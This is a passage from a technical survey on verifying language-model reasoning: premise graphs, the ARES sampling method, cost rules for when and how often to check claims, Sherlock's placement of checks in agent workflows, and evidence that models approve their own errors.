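| 3 | An electric bus costs $300,000 more | Documents | 7, 8 |
| 4 | It saves $25,000 a year | Documents | 5, 7, 8 |
| 5 | It saves $375,000 over its life | 2, 4 | 7, 8 |
| 6 | It never needs a second battery | 1, 2 | 7, 8 |
| 7 | The net gain is $75,000 | 3, 5, 6 | 8 |
| 8 | The city should buy electric buses | 7 | None |

Claim 1 is wrong, so claims 6, 7 and 8, which depend on it, lose their support. Claims 2 to 5 are unaffected. With only a numbered list, a system would have to doubt everything after the first error, including these four correct claims. With the graph, it can withdraw only the three that depend on claim 1. A claim that loses its support may still be true. The city might have other good reasons to buy the buses, but the system would have to supply them.

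The graph also shows when an error does not affect the conclusion. *DATUM* (2026), a system for checking spatial reasoning, looks for valid statements that lead from the inputs to the conclusion, so it does not flag a false statement on a side path. That works for judging one finished answer, but a gate should still reject the false statement because a later round might use it.

All this depends on the arrows being correct. Errors matter most where several lines of reasoning meet, and *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that one wrong connection there can corrupt the final answer. Claim 7 is such a point. If the graph left out the arrow from claim 6, the $75,000 gain would remain accepted even after someone discovered that the battery lasts only 8 years. The graph also can't include arrows from premises that nobody wrote down.

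### Finding the premises

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can identify which earlier steps each step in a reasoning chain depends on. It defines a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed.

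They tried two methods of finding a step's premises. In the first, they showed a model the problem, the solution so far and the next step, and asked for all of that step's premises at once. In the second, they asked about each earlier step separately, which takes 45 questions for a ten-step solution. The second method was slower and usually worse. Models tended to mark indirect premises as direct ones, which would be like marking claim 2 as a direct premise of claim 8 in the bus example.

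With the first method, the larger models found about 90 percent or more of the premises on four sets of mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 70B found over 96 percent on each set, but the smaller Qwen2.5-7B found only 60 to 73 percent. Solutions had about ten arrows on average, so a model that finds 90 percent misses about one per solution. Mukherjee and colleagues consider a missing premise much worse than an extra one, because a checker can still verify a step that has an extra premise. Extra arrows can still do harm later by spreading an error to claims that never depended on it. Between 14 and 31 percent of the arrows that GPT-4o drew were wrong.

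Once the graph exists, the method checks each step in three stages:

1. A model looks at the step alone and checks its calculations.
2. A model sees the step with its premises, assumes that the premises are correct, and judges whether the step follows.
3. A program follows the arrows. If a step passed but one of its premises failed, the program marks the step as a propagated error.

The baseline model saw the problem and the full solution up to that point and classified the step directly. The paper reports that identifying errors from premises alone was 6 to 16 points more accurate. Individual results varied more widely, from a loss of 5 points for the smallest Llama model on competition problems to a gain of 17 for Qwen2.5-72B on grade-school ones.

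The benefit is clearest in grade-school solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The table gives the share of each kind of step that the checker labelled correctly.

| Checker and what it saw | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Propagated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, full solution so far | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, full solution so far | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
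| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

Much of the improvement in the last column comes from using a program that follows arrows to spot propagated errors. This also increases false rejections. Llama 3.1 70B failed to recognise 11 percent of correct steps, up from 3 percent.

The data has two limitations. Another model, o1-preview, supplied the reference labels for premises and errors. The researchers reviewed 71 samples and disagreed with 4 of its premise labels and 5 of its error labels. Checkers also did better on errors that GPT-4o had planted than on natural ones, so tests with planted errors can overstate how well a checker works.

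*When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents an interactive tool for diagnosing reasoning errors, later used this method, giving GPT-5 nearly the same instructions for finding the premises of each checkable step. *VeryTrace* (2026) instead makes the reasoning model declare its premises as it writes, using a small formal language. A program checks the arithmetic and the order of dependencies, and a language model reviews what the program cannot, such as common-sense inferences. These inferences must still follow one of a few set patterns and name their premises. This approach avoids guessing at premises afterwards, but it works only if the designer controls how the reasoning model writes.

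### Checking in blocks

Ordinary prose does not always divide neatly into single claims with short lists of premises. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph of Verification*, treat the size of the unit and the amount of context as two separate choices. A unit can be one claim or a block, such as a paragraph, and the context can be the direct premises alone or everything accepted so far. In either case, the checker works in an order that puts premises before conclusions, and a unit passes only if

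all its premises have passed, and the checker finds that it follows from the accepted context.

The check stops at the first failure. If the whole solution is a single block, the method reduces to ordinary whole-chain checking.

To test the smallest units, the researchers used triangles of sums, in which each new row adds neighbouring pairs from the row above until one number is left. Eight starting numbers need 28 additions. The researchers changed one digit of one sum in half the triangles, then scored checkers by combining the share of correct triangles accepted with the share of faulty ones whose first error the checker found. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the whole triangle at once, its score fell from 99.6 with two starting numbers to 49.5 with eight, even though it was told to examine every equation. When it saw one addition at a time, it scored 98.1 with eight. The test shows how much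 the surrounding text can harm a checker that can judge each step, although a calculator would do this job perfectly.

For solutions written in prose, Fang and colleagues checked one paragraph at a time and showed the checker every earlier accepted paragraph. With this method, Qwen2.5-32B found the first error in 55.0 percent of faulty solutions to olympiad problems, compared with 22.4 percent with whole-chain checking. On competition problems, its combined score was 72.7 with this method, 66.5 with premise-augmented chains and 49.4 with whole-chain checking. These scores support Fang and colleagues' argument that extracting a minimal set of premises is too fragile for loosely written text.

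Checking in blocks has drawbacks too. With Llama 3.3 70B as the checker, the share of correct olympiad solutions that passed fell from 90.0 to 64.6 percent. Every extra check can wrongly reject a correct solution. If eight checks each independently reject a correct paragraph 5 percent of the time, about a third of all correct solutions will be rejected. Rejecting a block also identifies the error less precisely than rejecting a single claim, and an early error in a block can still mislead the checker about later lines.

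Whole-chain checking is often good enough for deciding whether to accept a finished solution, and *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) calls it a strong baseline in many mathematical settings. A gate cannot rely on whole-chain checking because it must act before the solution is finished. Checking smaller units does not make the verdicts better grounded. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that a checker can judge units of any size by a model's opinion or against objective facts.

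### Judging claims only on accepted ones

Fang and colleagues' method stops at the first error, and both it and premise-augmented chains make yes-or-no decisions. Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability (ARES), from You et al., continues to the end of the chain and allows for uncertainty. It needs an entailment model, which scores from 0 to 1 how well a set of premises supports a claim. In the experiments, this was a language model that chose one of seven labels, from "very likely" (1.0) through "likely" (0.8) to "very unlikely" (0).

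The difficulty is choosing which premises to give the entailment model. One of You and colleagues' examples gives a fact and a list of rules such as "from VD, derive H3". The first two steps of the reasoning are correct. The third derives SG from AZ using a rule that is not on the list, and the fourth uses a listed rule to derive C6 from SG. A model that judged the whole chain scored the third step 0 but the fourth 1.0, because C6 does follow from SG. The entailment model also accepted the fourth step when given all the earlier claims. When given only the original claims, it rejected the fourth step but also rejected a correct one, because the intermediate results that step relied on were not included. ARES judged all four steps correctly, scoring the first two 0.79 and 0.82 and the other two 0.

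ARES judges each claim only on claims already accepted, as LogicTrack does, but it accepts doubtful claims with a probability. Suppose the manufacturer's page is ambiguous and the entailment model gives 0.8 to the claim that the battery lasts 15 years. If that claim is accepted, the claim that the bus needs no second battery scores 1.0, and if not, it scores 0. Its overall score is

0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

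The $75,000 gain inherits the same 0.8. A checker that assumed each premise was true would give both later claims 1.0, and those scores would not reflect the doubt about the battery.

In general, a claim's score is the average support it gets from every possible set of accepted earlier claims, weighted by the probability of each set:

τ = Σ Pr(S) × E(S, claim),

where S is a set of accepted claims and E is the entailment model's number. With 29 earlier claims there are over 500 million sets, so ARES estimates the average by sampling:

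1. Make N copies of the problem. In each copy, keep each given claim with a probability set in advance (0.95 in the main experiments).
2. For the next derived claim, ask the entailment model how well the claims kept in each copy support it.
3. Average these numbers over the copies to get the claim's score.
4. In each copy, keep the claim with a probability equal to its number in that copy, and otherwise drop it.
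5. Repeat from step 2 until no claims are left.

If a battery claim scores 0.8, about 212 of 265 copies keep it and 53 drop it. Each copy then continues with its own set of premises. Later claims cannot affect earlier scores, so a gate could in principle run the procedure while the reasoning is still in progress. You et al. tested it on finished chains.

The guarantee concerns the number of copies. For m derived claims, if

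N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated score is within ε of the exact one. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of N independent numbers between 0 and 1 misses its true value by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Adding this up over m claims gives at most 2me^(−2Nε²), and setting that equal to δ gives the formula. Ten claims with ε and δ both at 0.1 need 265 copies. Fifty claims need only 346, but halving ε quadruples the number.

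In practice the method needs fewer calls to the model, because many copies contain the same premises and can share one call. The experiments used between 3 and 31 percent of the theoretical number of samples. Raising ε to 0.4 cut the number of copies for ten claims to 17. This barely changed the score on artificial chains, but on one set of mathematics problems the score fell from 64.0 to 59.5.

### How well ARES works

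You et al. tested ARES on four datasets. PRMBench contains mathematics solutions with altered steps, and DeltaBench contains long reasoning chains. The researchers built the other two to produce propagated errors. ClaimTrees uses abstract rules like those in the example above, with one rule missing, and CaptainCookRecipes uses cooking steps with one ingredient missing. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound claims, multiplied by 100.

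| Dataset and model | ARES | Each claim judged on all earlier ones | Whole chain judged at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench, GPT-4o-mini | 64.0 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| PRMBench, Qwen3-4B | 63.6 | 64.1 | 67.5 |
| DeltaBench, GPT-4o-mini | 70.8 | 69.9 | 38.1 |
| DeltaBench, Qwen3-4B | 49.8 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| ClaimTrees, GPT-4o-mini | 90.3 | 49.1 | 62.8 |
| ClaimTrees, Qwen3-4B | 72.3 | 48.0 | 50.2 |
| CaptainCookRecipes, GPT-4o-mini | 63.3 | 42.8 | 53.0 |
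| CaptainCookRecipes, Qwen3-4B | 51.7 | 38.4 | 36.6 |

The 90.3 on ClaimTrees is the best result, and ARES's advantage grows with the length of the chain. On chains of 50 steps, ARES scored 87, while judging each claim on all earlier ones scored 34, about what a checker would get by giving every claim the same verdict. When the researchers inserted errors that no later step used, the methods did about equally well, so ARES's advantage comes from handling errors that carry over into later steps, as it was designed to do.

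On PRMBench, a plain judge that read the whole chain matched ARES when both used GPT-4o-mini and beat it when both used Qwen3-4B. On DeltaBench, ARES was barely ahead of the simpler step-by-step method with one model and slightly behind it with the other. You et al. explain that natural datasets contain few propagated errors and do not always label them. They add on their research blog, DebugML, that such datasets often mark only the first error in a chain. These benchmarks may therefore understate what ARES can do, while ClaimTrees, where a single missing rule makes every later step unsound, suits it best. Designers can tell which case is closer to their own system by measuring how errors compound in it.

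The entailment model matters as much as the procedure. Qwen3-4B often accepted whatever claim came next, and ARES cannot correct that. Better models could also reduce ARES's advantage over checking a whole chain at once, if they can keep track of which steps have failed. Both models in these tests are small and well behind current ones.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only sampling error. With 265 copies, the score will be nearly the same as the exact calculation with the same entailment model. If that model wrongly assigns probability 1 to 5x = 9x − 20 following from x/(3x − 7) = 3/5, the exact score is wrong, and more copies will only reproduce it more precisely. The guarantee also doesn't determine what score a claim needs in order to pass. You et al. chose their thresholds using labelled examples, and a new application would need its own.

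A low score means that the accepted claims do not support the claim being checked, but that claim may still be true. ARES does not change how the reasoning was split, so a claim that combines several statements can contain an error despite a high score.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the given claims. ARES can leave some of them out at random, but it never checks whether they are true. If the wrong thickness for Wilke's shelf bracket had been a given claim, every stress correctly derived from it could have scored high.

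## Deciding which claims to check and how often

Checking every claim carefully is rarely affordable, so a designer needs a rule for when a check is worth its cost. For a single claim, the rule is to check if

q × c × L > K,

where q is the chance that the claim is wrong, c is the chance that the check catches a wrong claim, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and K is the cost of the check. L and K must be in the same unit, such as dollars or minutes. If the check also rejects correct claims, the cost of redoing them belongs in K.

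Suppose a coding agent renames a variable in a scratch copy of a program, and a test suite will soon run on the copy. The edit is wrong 5 percent of the time, a reviewing model would catch 80 percent of the errors, and a missed error takes three minutes to fix. The review saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 3 minutes on average, or about seven seconds. If the review takes half a minute, the agent should skip it.

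Just before the city signs a contract for 40 buses, it could check the claim that the bus battery lasts 15 years. If the claim is wrong, the city would lose $45,000 per bus, so L is $1.8 million. Using the same 5 and 80 percent figures, a check is worth up to $72,000, and an employee could reread the manufacturer's documents for perhaps $100. The check would still pay for itself even if the claim had only a 1 in 14,000 chance of being wrong.

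L also depends on when the check happens. Once the city has signed, finding the error no longer avoids the loss. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which studies checks on an agent's actions before they take effect, adds that later checks can miss silent damage. For example, a test will pass if it does not cover the part of a file the agent corrupted.

### When a check cannot change the decision

The simple rule assumes that the system would go ahead without the check and would stop if the claim failed. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) drops this assumption. An agent has a premise that may be false, and it can act on the premise, abstain, or pay for a check first. Acting on a false premise costs θ and abstaining costs κ. If p⁺ is the chance that the premise is false after passing the check, and p⁻ the chance that it is false after failing, the check can be worth paying for only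 when

κ / p⁻ < θ < κ / p⁺.

Below this range, the agent would act even if the premise failed. Above it, the agent would abstain even if the premise passed.

Suppose again that the premise is wrong 5 percent of the time and the checker catches 80 percent of errors, but it also rejects 5 percent of correct claims. A premise that passes has a 1.1 percent chance of being false, and one that fails has a 46 percent chance. If abstaining costs $10,000, the check is useless when acting on a false premise would cost less than about $22,000 or more than about $910,000. Above that upper limit, the agent needs a better checker. A perfect checker would be useful however high the stakes were, and it would be worth up to $9,500 here, which is the cost of abstaining times the chance that the premise is true.

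Language models often misjudge whether a check is worth buying. In one scenario from *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), a team could pay 0.30 to test a source, which would lower its expected loss by only 0.046. Six of the seven models bought the test. In 17 scenarios, neither available test would have reduced later costs, even if it were free.

A fixed confidence threshold treats a 90 percent confident guess the same way whether a mistake would waste a minute or lose a million dollars. An explicit calculation of whether to check can take those stakes into account. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected benefit of asking the user a question against the effort of answering it. Across four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this did at least as well as the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds.

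### How far apart to space checks

In a long run of similar steps, the designer must decide how many steps the system takes between checks. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e and a perfect check takes as much work as V steps. If a check finds an error, the system redoes all T steps since the previous check.

Each attempt at a segment costs T + V and succeeds with probability (1 − e)ᵀ, so the system needs 1/(1 − e)ᵀ attempts on average. Dividing the total by the T useful steps gives

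cost per useful step = (T + V) / [T(1 − e)ᵀ].

When errors are rare, this is close to 1 + V/T + eT. The V/T term is the cost of checking, which falls as segments get longer, and eT is the cost of redoing work, which rises. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, at

T ≈ √(V/e).

If the error rate is 1 percent and a check takes as much work as one step, it is best to check about every ten steps. The table shows the work required for a task of 100 steps.

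| Steps between checks | Chance that a segment passes first time | Cost per useful step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 2.02 |
| 5 | 95% | 1.26 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 82% | 1.28 |
| 50 | 61% | 1.69 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.76 |

Checking every step doubles the work. Checking only at the end nearly triples it, because 63 percent of attempts fail and must restart from the first step. Between these extremes, the exact spacing matters little. Checking every 5 or 20 steps takes less than 6 percent more work than checking every 10. A rough estimate of e is therefore enough, since an estimate four times too high or too low changes the spacing only by a factor of two.

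Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the exact optimum:

T = ½ [√(V² + 4V/β) − V], where β = −ln(1 − e).

In the example this gives 9.5 steps, and checking every 9 steps costs exactly as much as checking every 10.

### Silent errors in computing

Operators of large computers face a similar problem when they decide how often to save the state of a long calculation. In 1974, J. W. Young published a formula for the best interval, about √(2Cμ), where C is the time needed to save and μ is the average time between failures. With C in place of V and μ in place of 1/e, this is √2 times the spacing above. Young's formula is for crashes, which stop the machine at once and on average waste half a segment. A silent error, such as a flipped bit in memory, wastes the whole segment because it goes undetected until the next check. Wrong claims in a chain of reasoning usually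 behave like silent errors.

Saving unchecked work more often can increase the risk of having to start over. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) modelled a ten-day calculation on a machine that keeps only its last three saved states. If an error is detected late, all three may already contain it, in which case the calculation has to start over. In one scenario the risk of this was 1 in 2,617. When they made saving ten times faster, the recommended interval between saves fell from about 100 minutes to under 35, so the three states covered a much shorter period and the risk rose to 1 in 2. Checking each state immediately before saving it removes this risk. Similarly, an agent that keeps its last three drafts can't recover by going back to them if it wrote all three after misreading the battery life.

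The best pattern depends on whether saving or checking takes less time. If saving is slow, running several checks per save reduces wasted work, until the time spent on extra checks exceeds the time they gain. If saving is very fast, the machine can save more often than it checks. With a 6-second save and a 100-second check, the best pattern was one check for every three saves. When a check fails, the machine goes back through the saved states and checks each until it finds a good one. Language-model agents can usually save more often than they check, since copying their notes takes almost no time.

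### Testing the formula on language models

Zhao and colleagues tested their formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model got about 4.9 percent of the steps wrong. A program checked each segment without error, and the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, gave the lowest measured totals, as they had predicted. When they checked every four steps and counted each check as one call, they predicted a total of 24.4 calls per chain and measured 24.2.

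These conditions favoured the formula because the program could check sixteen steps as easily as one. A model that checks written reasoning has more to read when the segment is longer. Zhao and colleagues show that if the work of a check grows in proportion to the segment's length, checking every step is best, because longer segments don't reduce the total work of checking and waste more when they fail. Checking less often saves only the work that each check requires regardless of length, such as starting a test suite or interrupting a person.

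The formula also assumes the same error rate at every step, but GPT-6 Astra's varied sharply within a chain. The formula can still give a range. If the error rate always stays between two limits, whatever happened earlier in the chain, the true value lies between the formula's results for those limits.

When errors cluster, e should be the error rate after correct steps, as with chain reliability. For Rahman and colleagues' software agents, this rate was 3.0 percent, so a check that takes as much work as one step should come about every six steps. But after a mistake, those agents solved the task about three quarters of the time. If they repaired three quarters of their mistakes before the next check, and the check covered only the current state of the program, the effective rate would be about 0.75 percent and the best spacing about 12 steps. The right spacing for such agents is probably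 between 6 and 12 steps.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, varied the spacing between checks in a search for solutions to mathematics problems. At each check, a scoring model ranked the partial solutions and kept the most promising, rather than accepting or rejecting each one. The strongest solver did best with a check every three steps. On 500 problems, this reached 88 percent accuracy with about a quarter of the computation that checking every step needed to reach 87.5 percent. A weaker solver did best with a check at every step. Both results fit the formula, which calls for wider spacing when the error rate is lower.

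A third result does not fit with the others. On harder competition problems, wider spacing between checks tended to do better for all the solvers once they had enough computation, even though errors should be more common there. Chen and colleagues suggest that the scoring model may be less reliable on such problems, or that a broader search may help more.

Spacing checks evenly makes sense only when the steps are alike. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) describes a method that puts more checks where the choice of the next step seems uncertain. A program first discards candidate steps that break explicit rules, for example by using an undefined symbol. A learned score ranks the rest, and the spread of the scores determines how many candidates go to a compute-intensive checker. Only this checker can accept a step. On competition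 mathematics, the method was more accurate than three standard methods and used 44 percent fewer calls to the checker. The spread is a debatable sign of uncertainty, though, since widely spread scores can also mean that one candidate is clearly the best.

Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) surveyed 77 works on agent workflows in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* and likewise concluded that checks are most useful when they are meaningful and use few resources. They recommend running unit tests on a new program before any resource-intensive debugging, but not sending every minor retrieval or formatting step to a checker that uses a lot of resources.

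### Sherlock

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides where to put checks, which kind to use and what to do while waiting for the result. It is designed for workflows in which a planning model divides a task into subtasks and a language model carries out each one. The workflow forms a graph like the premise graph, with subtasks in place of claims.

The researchers first measured the time and cost of five kinds of check: having a model criticise its own answer, having a larger model criticise it, taking the majority of several answers, having a judge compare several answers, and letting models debate. Most of these checks produce a revised answer instead of a pass or fail. Checking one answer once took up to 28.9 times as long as answering without a check and cost up to 53.2 times as much. More expensive checks were not always more accurate, and some made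 the answers worse.

To find out which subtasks most needed checking, Ro and colleagues planted faults:

1. They ran a workflow normally and recorded the final answer.
2. They damaged one subtask by changing its instructions, removing context from earlier subtasks, or replacing its output with a faulty one.
3. They reran every subtask that depended on it and measured how much the accuracy of the final answer fell.
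4. They averaged the fall over the different faults to get a vulnerability score for that subtask.

About 29 percent of the faults changed the instructions, 19 percent removed context and 53 percent replaced the output. These shares came from an earlier study of how multi-agent systems fail. The experiment covered more than 100 workflows and 15,000 runs, with tasks in instruction following, mathematics and programming.

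Faults in the final subtask did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Faults in intermediate subtasks did the least, because later subtasks could often correct them. Subtasks that combined many inputs were more vulnerable than those with few, but the number of subtasks that used a subtask's output made little or no difference.

The placement algorithm follows from these results. Given a budget of k checks, it ranks the final subtask highest, then the first, then the intermediate ones in order of how many inputs they have, and checks the top k. If each round of the bus example were a subtask, a budget of two would cover the recommendation in round three and the reading of the documents in round one, where the battery error arose, but not the arithmetic in round two.

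A separate model chooses the kind of check for each subtask. The researchers trained it to maximise the gain in accuracy minus a multiple of the resources used, which is another form of the value-of-a-check rule.

### Running ahead of a check

Sherlock starts the next subtasks without waiting for a check to finish, but runs only as far ahead as the check's expected duration allows. It keeps the new work if the check confirms the checked output. If the check changes that output substantially, Sherlock discards all results that depended on the old version and reruns those subtasks with the corrected one.

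The expected waste is the chance that the check changes the output, multiplied by the amount of work done in the meantime. If checks leave 80 percent of outputs unchanged and the system is three subtasks ahead, it wastes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 subtasks on average, plus any checks on them. In the experiments, checks usually left 60 to 80 percent or more of outputs unchanged, but some checks on tool use left as few as 10 percent unchanged.

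This is compatible with a gate as long as the early results remain provisional. The system must not send an email, sign a contract or delete a file based on an output whose check is still pending.

Sherlock decides whether a change is substantial by measuring how many words the old and new outputs share in the same order. This measure matched real agreement fairly well for instruction following and tool use. It was no better than chance for code and mathematics, so Sherlock always discards the dependent work in those areas. The method could also fail on ordinary factual claims. "The battery lasts 15 years" and "The battery lasts 8 years" share four of their five words, so a lenient threshold would keep the calculation based on 15.

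Sherlock raised accuracy by an average of 18.3 percent compared with the same workflows without checks. Its checking cost 26.0 percent less than that of a method that searches for good workflows by trial and error. On programming tasks, running ahead cut the average time to a fully checked answer by 48.7 percent. With the same budget and kinds of check, Sherlock's placement of checks gave more accurate answers than placing them randomly or evenly.

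Some of the 18.3 percent gain may come from using a stronger model rather than from good placement of the checks. The model that did the subtasks had 8 billion parameters, and one of the available checks used a model with 70 billion to criticise its answers. Ro and colleagues also tested the placement on two of the three benchmarks they had derived it from.

### When later steps repair mistakes

The low importance of intermediate subtasks weakens the case for verification gates. If later steps repair most intermediate errors, many gates in the middle of a task will not be worth running.

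The result should also hold for tasks where later steps can test their inputs. A programming agent can run its code, and a subtask that combines several independent answers can compare them to detect one that disagrees with the others. Rahman and colleagues' software agents usually recovered in this way, but their terminal agents rarely did, so the finding does not hold even for all agents.

It should not carry over where later steps use their inputs without checking them. In the bus example, there was no reason to reopen the manufacturer's documents in round two, and no later agent in Wilke's engineering system remeasured the bracket. The wrong dimensions there came from the first agent, so Sherlock's order would have included a check on that agent even with a budget of only two checks. But if an intermediate agent had introduced the wrong thickness, the later agents could not have repaired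 it either.

The finding also depends on judging a workflow only by its final answer. A research report can reach the right conclusion and still contain a false intermediate claim that a reader later relies on. An intermediate step may also take an action that correct reasoning afterwards cannot undo.

The planted faults may have been easier to repair than natural ones. A subtask has a good chance of detecting an incoherent input, but a mistaken battery lifetime of 15 years is harder to detect because it is plausible. Mukherjee and colleagues found that checkers did better on planted errors than on natural ones, and the same may be true of later steps in a workflow.

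A vulnerability score measures how much harm an error would do, but not how likely the error is. The value of a check depends on both. Suppose the final subtask is wrong 2 percent of the time and each error lowers the accuracy of the final answer by 60 points, while an intermediate subtask is wrong 20 percent of the time and each error lowers it by 15 points. On average, errors in the final subtask lower accuracy by 1.2 points and errors in the intermediate subtask lower it by 3. If a check catches the same share of errors in both subtasks and takes the same resources, the intermediate subtask should be checked first, although Sherlock's order would put it last.

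A designer can measure each step's error rate by running it on labelled examples. To measure the harm an error causes, the designer can replace a correct output with a plausible wrong one, such as changing 8 years to 15, then rerun the later steps and count how often the conclusion changes.

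## Choosing a model, a tool or a proof checker

The value of a check depends on c, the chance that it catches a wrong claim. The examples so far set c at 80 percent, but c is not fixed for any checker. The same checker can catch most of one model's errors and few of another's. Checkers also differ in what information they can use, how many correct claims they reject, and what they cost to run.

### The model that made the claim

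The simplest choice is to ask the model to check its own claims. This needs no second system, and the model already has the documents and the history of the task. But whatever led it to make a mistake may also lead it to approve that mistake.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct their own errors because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. Tsui planted the same error in one of two places. It appeared either in the model's own answer, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, to which the model replied. Tsui measured the difference as

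1 − (success with the error in the model's answer) / (success with the error in the user's message).

On average, 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering recovered from errors in their own answers 64.5 percent less often than from the same errors in users' messages. With that drop, a model that recovered from 60 percent of the errors in users' messages would recover from about 21 percent of the same errors in its own answers. The 64.5 percent is a relative drop, measured without asking the models to check anything, so it is not the share of a model's own errors that survive a self-check.

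Tsui traces the drop to training examples, which rarely show a model correcting itself. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the drop by 89.3 percent, and models that reason at length showed little or no drop. But natural errors were much harder to catch than planted ones. When Tsui attributed models' uncorrected mistakes to the user, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them.

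A gate would normally request a check explicitly, and it can do so in a new session that leaves out the history of the work. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The model found 28.3 percent of the errors when it reviewed the work in the original session and 27.1 percent in a fresh session. Reviews in the fresh session raised fewer false alarms, but their overall advantage was not statistically significant. They were clearly better than a second review in the original session. A second review is therefore better done in a fresh session, although the model still missed nearly three quarters of the errors there.

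*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more readily models accept their own mistakes than those of other models. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh session. On average, they accepted 71.0 percent of the wrong ones. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the researchers found that the odds of a checker accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a checker that accepts 60 percent of other models' errors would accept 78 to 93 percent of its own.

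Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much. When the first answer was wrong, the new answer was the same or compatible with it 79.0 percent of the time. *SVSR* (2026) reports a related bias in other visual reasoning tasks. Solving the problem again was more accurate overall than looking for a contradiction, but its verdicts were less balanced and leaned towards confirming the answer.

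Jin and colleagues got better results by asking a narrower question. Their method, MirageCheck, rechecks an accepted answer in three stages:

1. The model answers again without seeing the first answer, then turns any disagreement into a neutral question about one visible detail.
2. A fresh session sees only the image and that question, and records what it observes.
3. Another session compares the recorded observation with both answers, in random order. The first answer stands only if the observation supports it.

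This lowered false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that kept the answer hidden. But an early version that caught 23.9 percent of false acceptances also withdrew 12.1 percent of correct ones. The same idea works for text. In the bus example, "Which part does the 15-year figure describe?" is a better test than "Is the battery claim correct?" because the answer has to come from the document.

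The six medical models had at most about 8 billion parameters. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so.

### A different model

A second model lacks the first one's bias toward its own answers, but it may still miss their errors. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models both as generators, which solve problems, and as verifiers, which judge solutions. Every verifier judged solutions from every generator without an answer key, giving 225 pairs. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 testing knowledge and 901 requiring reasoning about text.

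Most verifiers reliably recognised correct solutions from any generator, but their ability to catch wrong ones depended heavily on which model had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. The two Qwen models belong to the same family, which may explain part of the difference, but the pattern held for nearly all the verifiers and in all three subjects. The comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

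Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kinds of mistakes generators make. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other errors visible on the surface. A strong generator may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so every later line looks right. When the researchers had another model look for surface errors, it found fewer in the work of stronger generators.

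A better reasoning model can therefore lose part of its advantage once a verifier filters its claims. Suppose a weak model is right 60 percent of the time and a strong one 85 percent, and the verifier catches 68 percent of the weak model's errors but only 17 percent of the strong model's. Out of 100 claims, about 13 wrong ones get through from the weak model and 12 from the strong one. The strong model still supplies more correct claims, but the verifier does very little to improve its reliability. Filtering can also make a weaker model competitive. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering solutions with GPT-4o narrowed the gap between a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 27-billion-parameter one from 10.3 points to 2.5.

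Hard problems lead to false rejections because verifiers tend to work out their own solution and compare, so they reject a correct answer when their own is wrong. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1 percent of the false rejections on the hard problems. A more capable verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics, the average of the two success rates (accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones) levelled off at around 65 percent, while guessing would score 50 percent.

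The models in this grid are now old, and today's would score higher. Scores probably still depend on the generator, because current gates have to catch errors from current models. Frontier judges also struggled to locate the first mistake in Rahman and colleagues' agent runs.

### Error rates of rules, judges and self-written tests

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of checkers used to reward models in training. They found that fixed rules for comparing an answer with a known one mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Which error is more common can change with what a checker tests and who built it. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics, accepted only 2.0 percent of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

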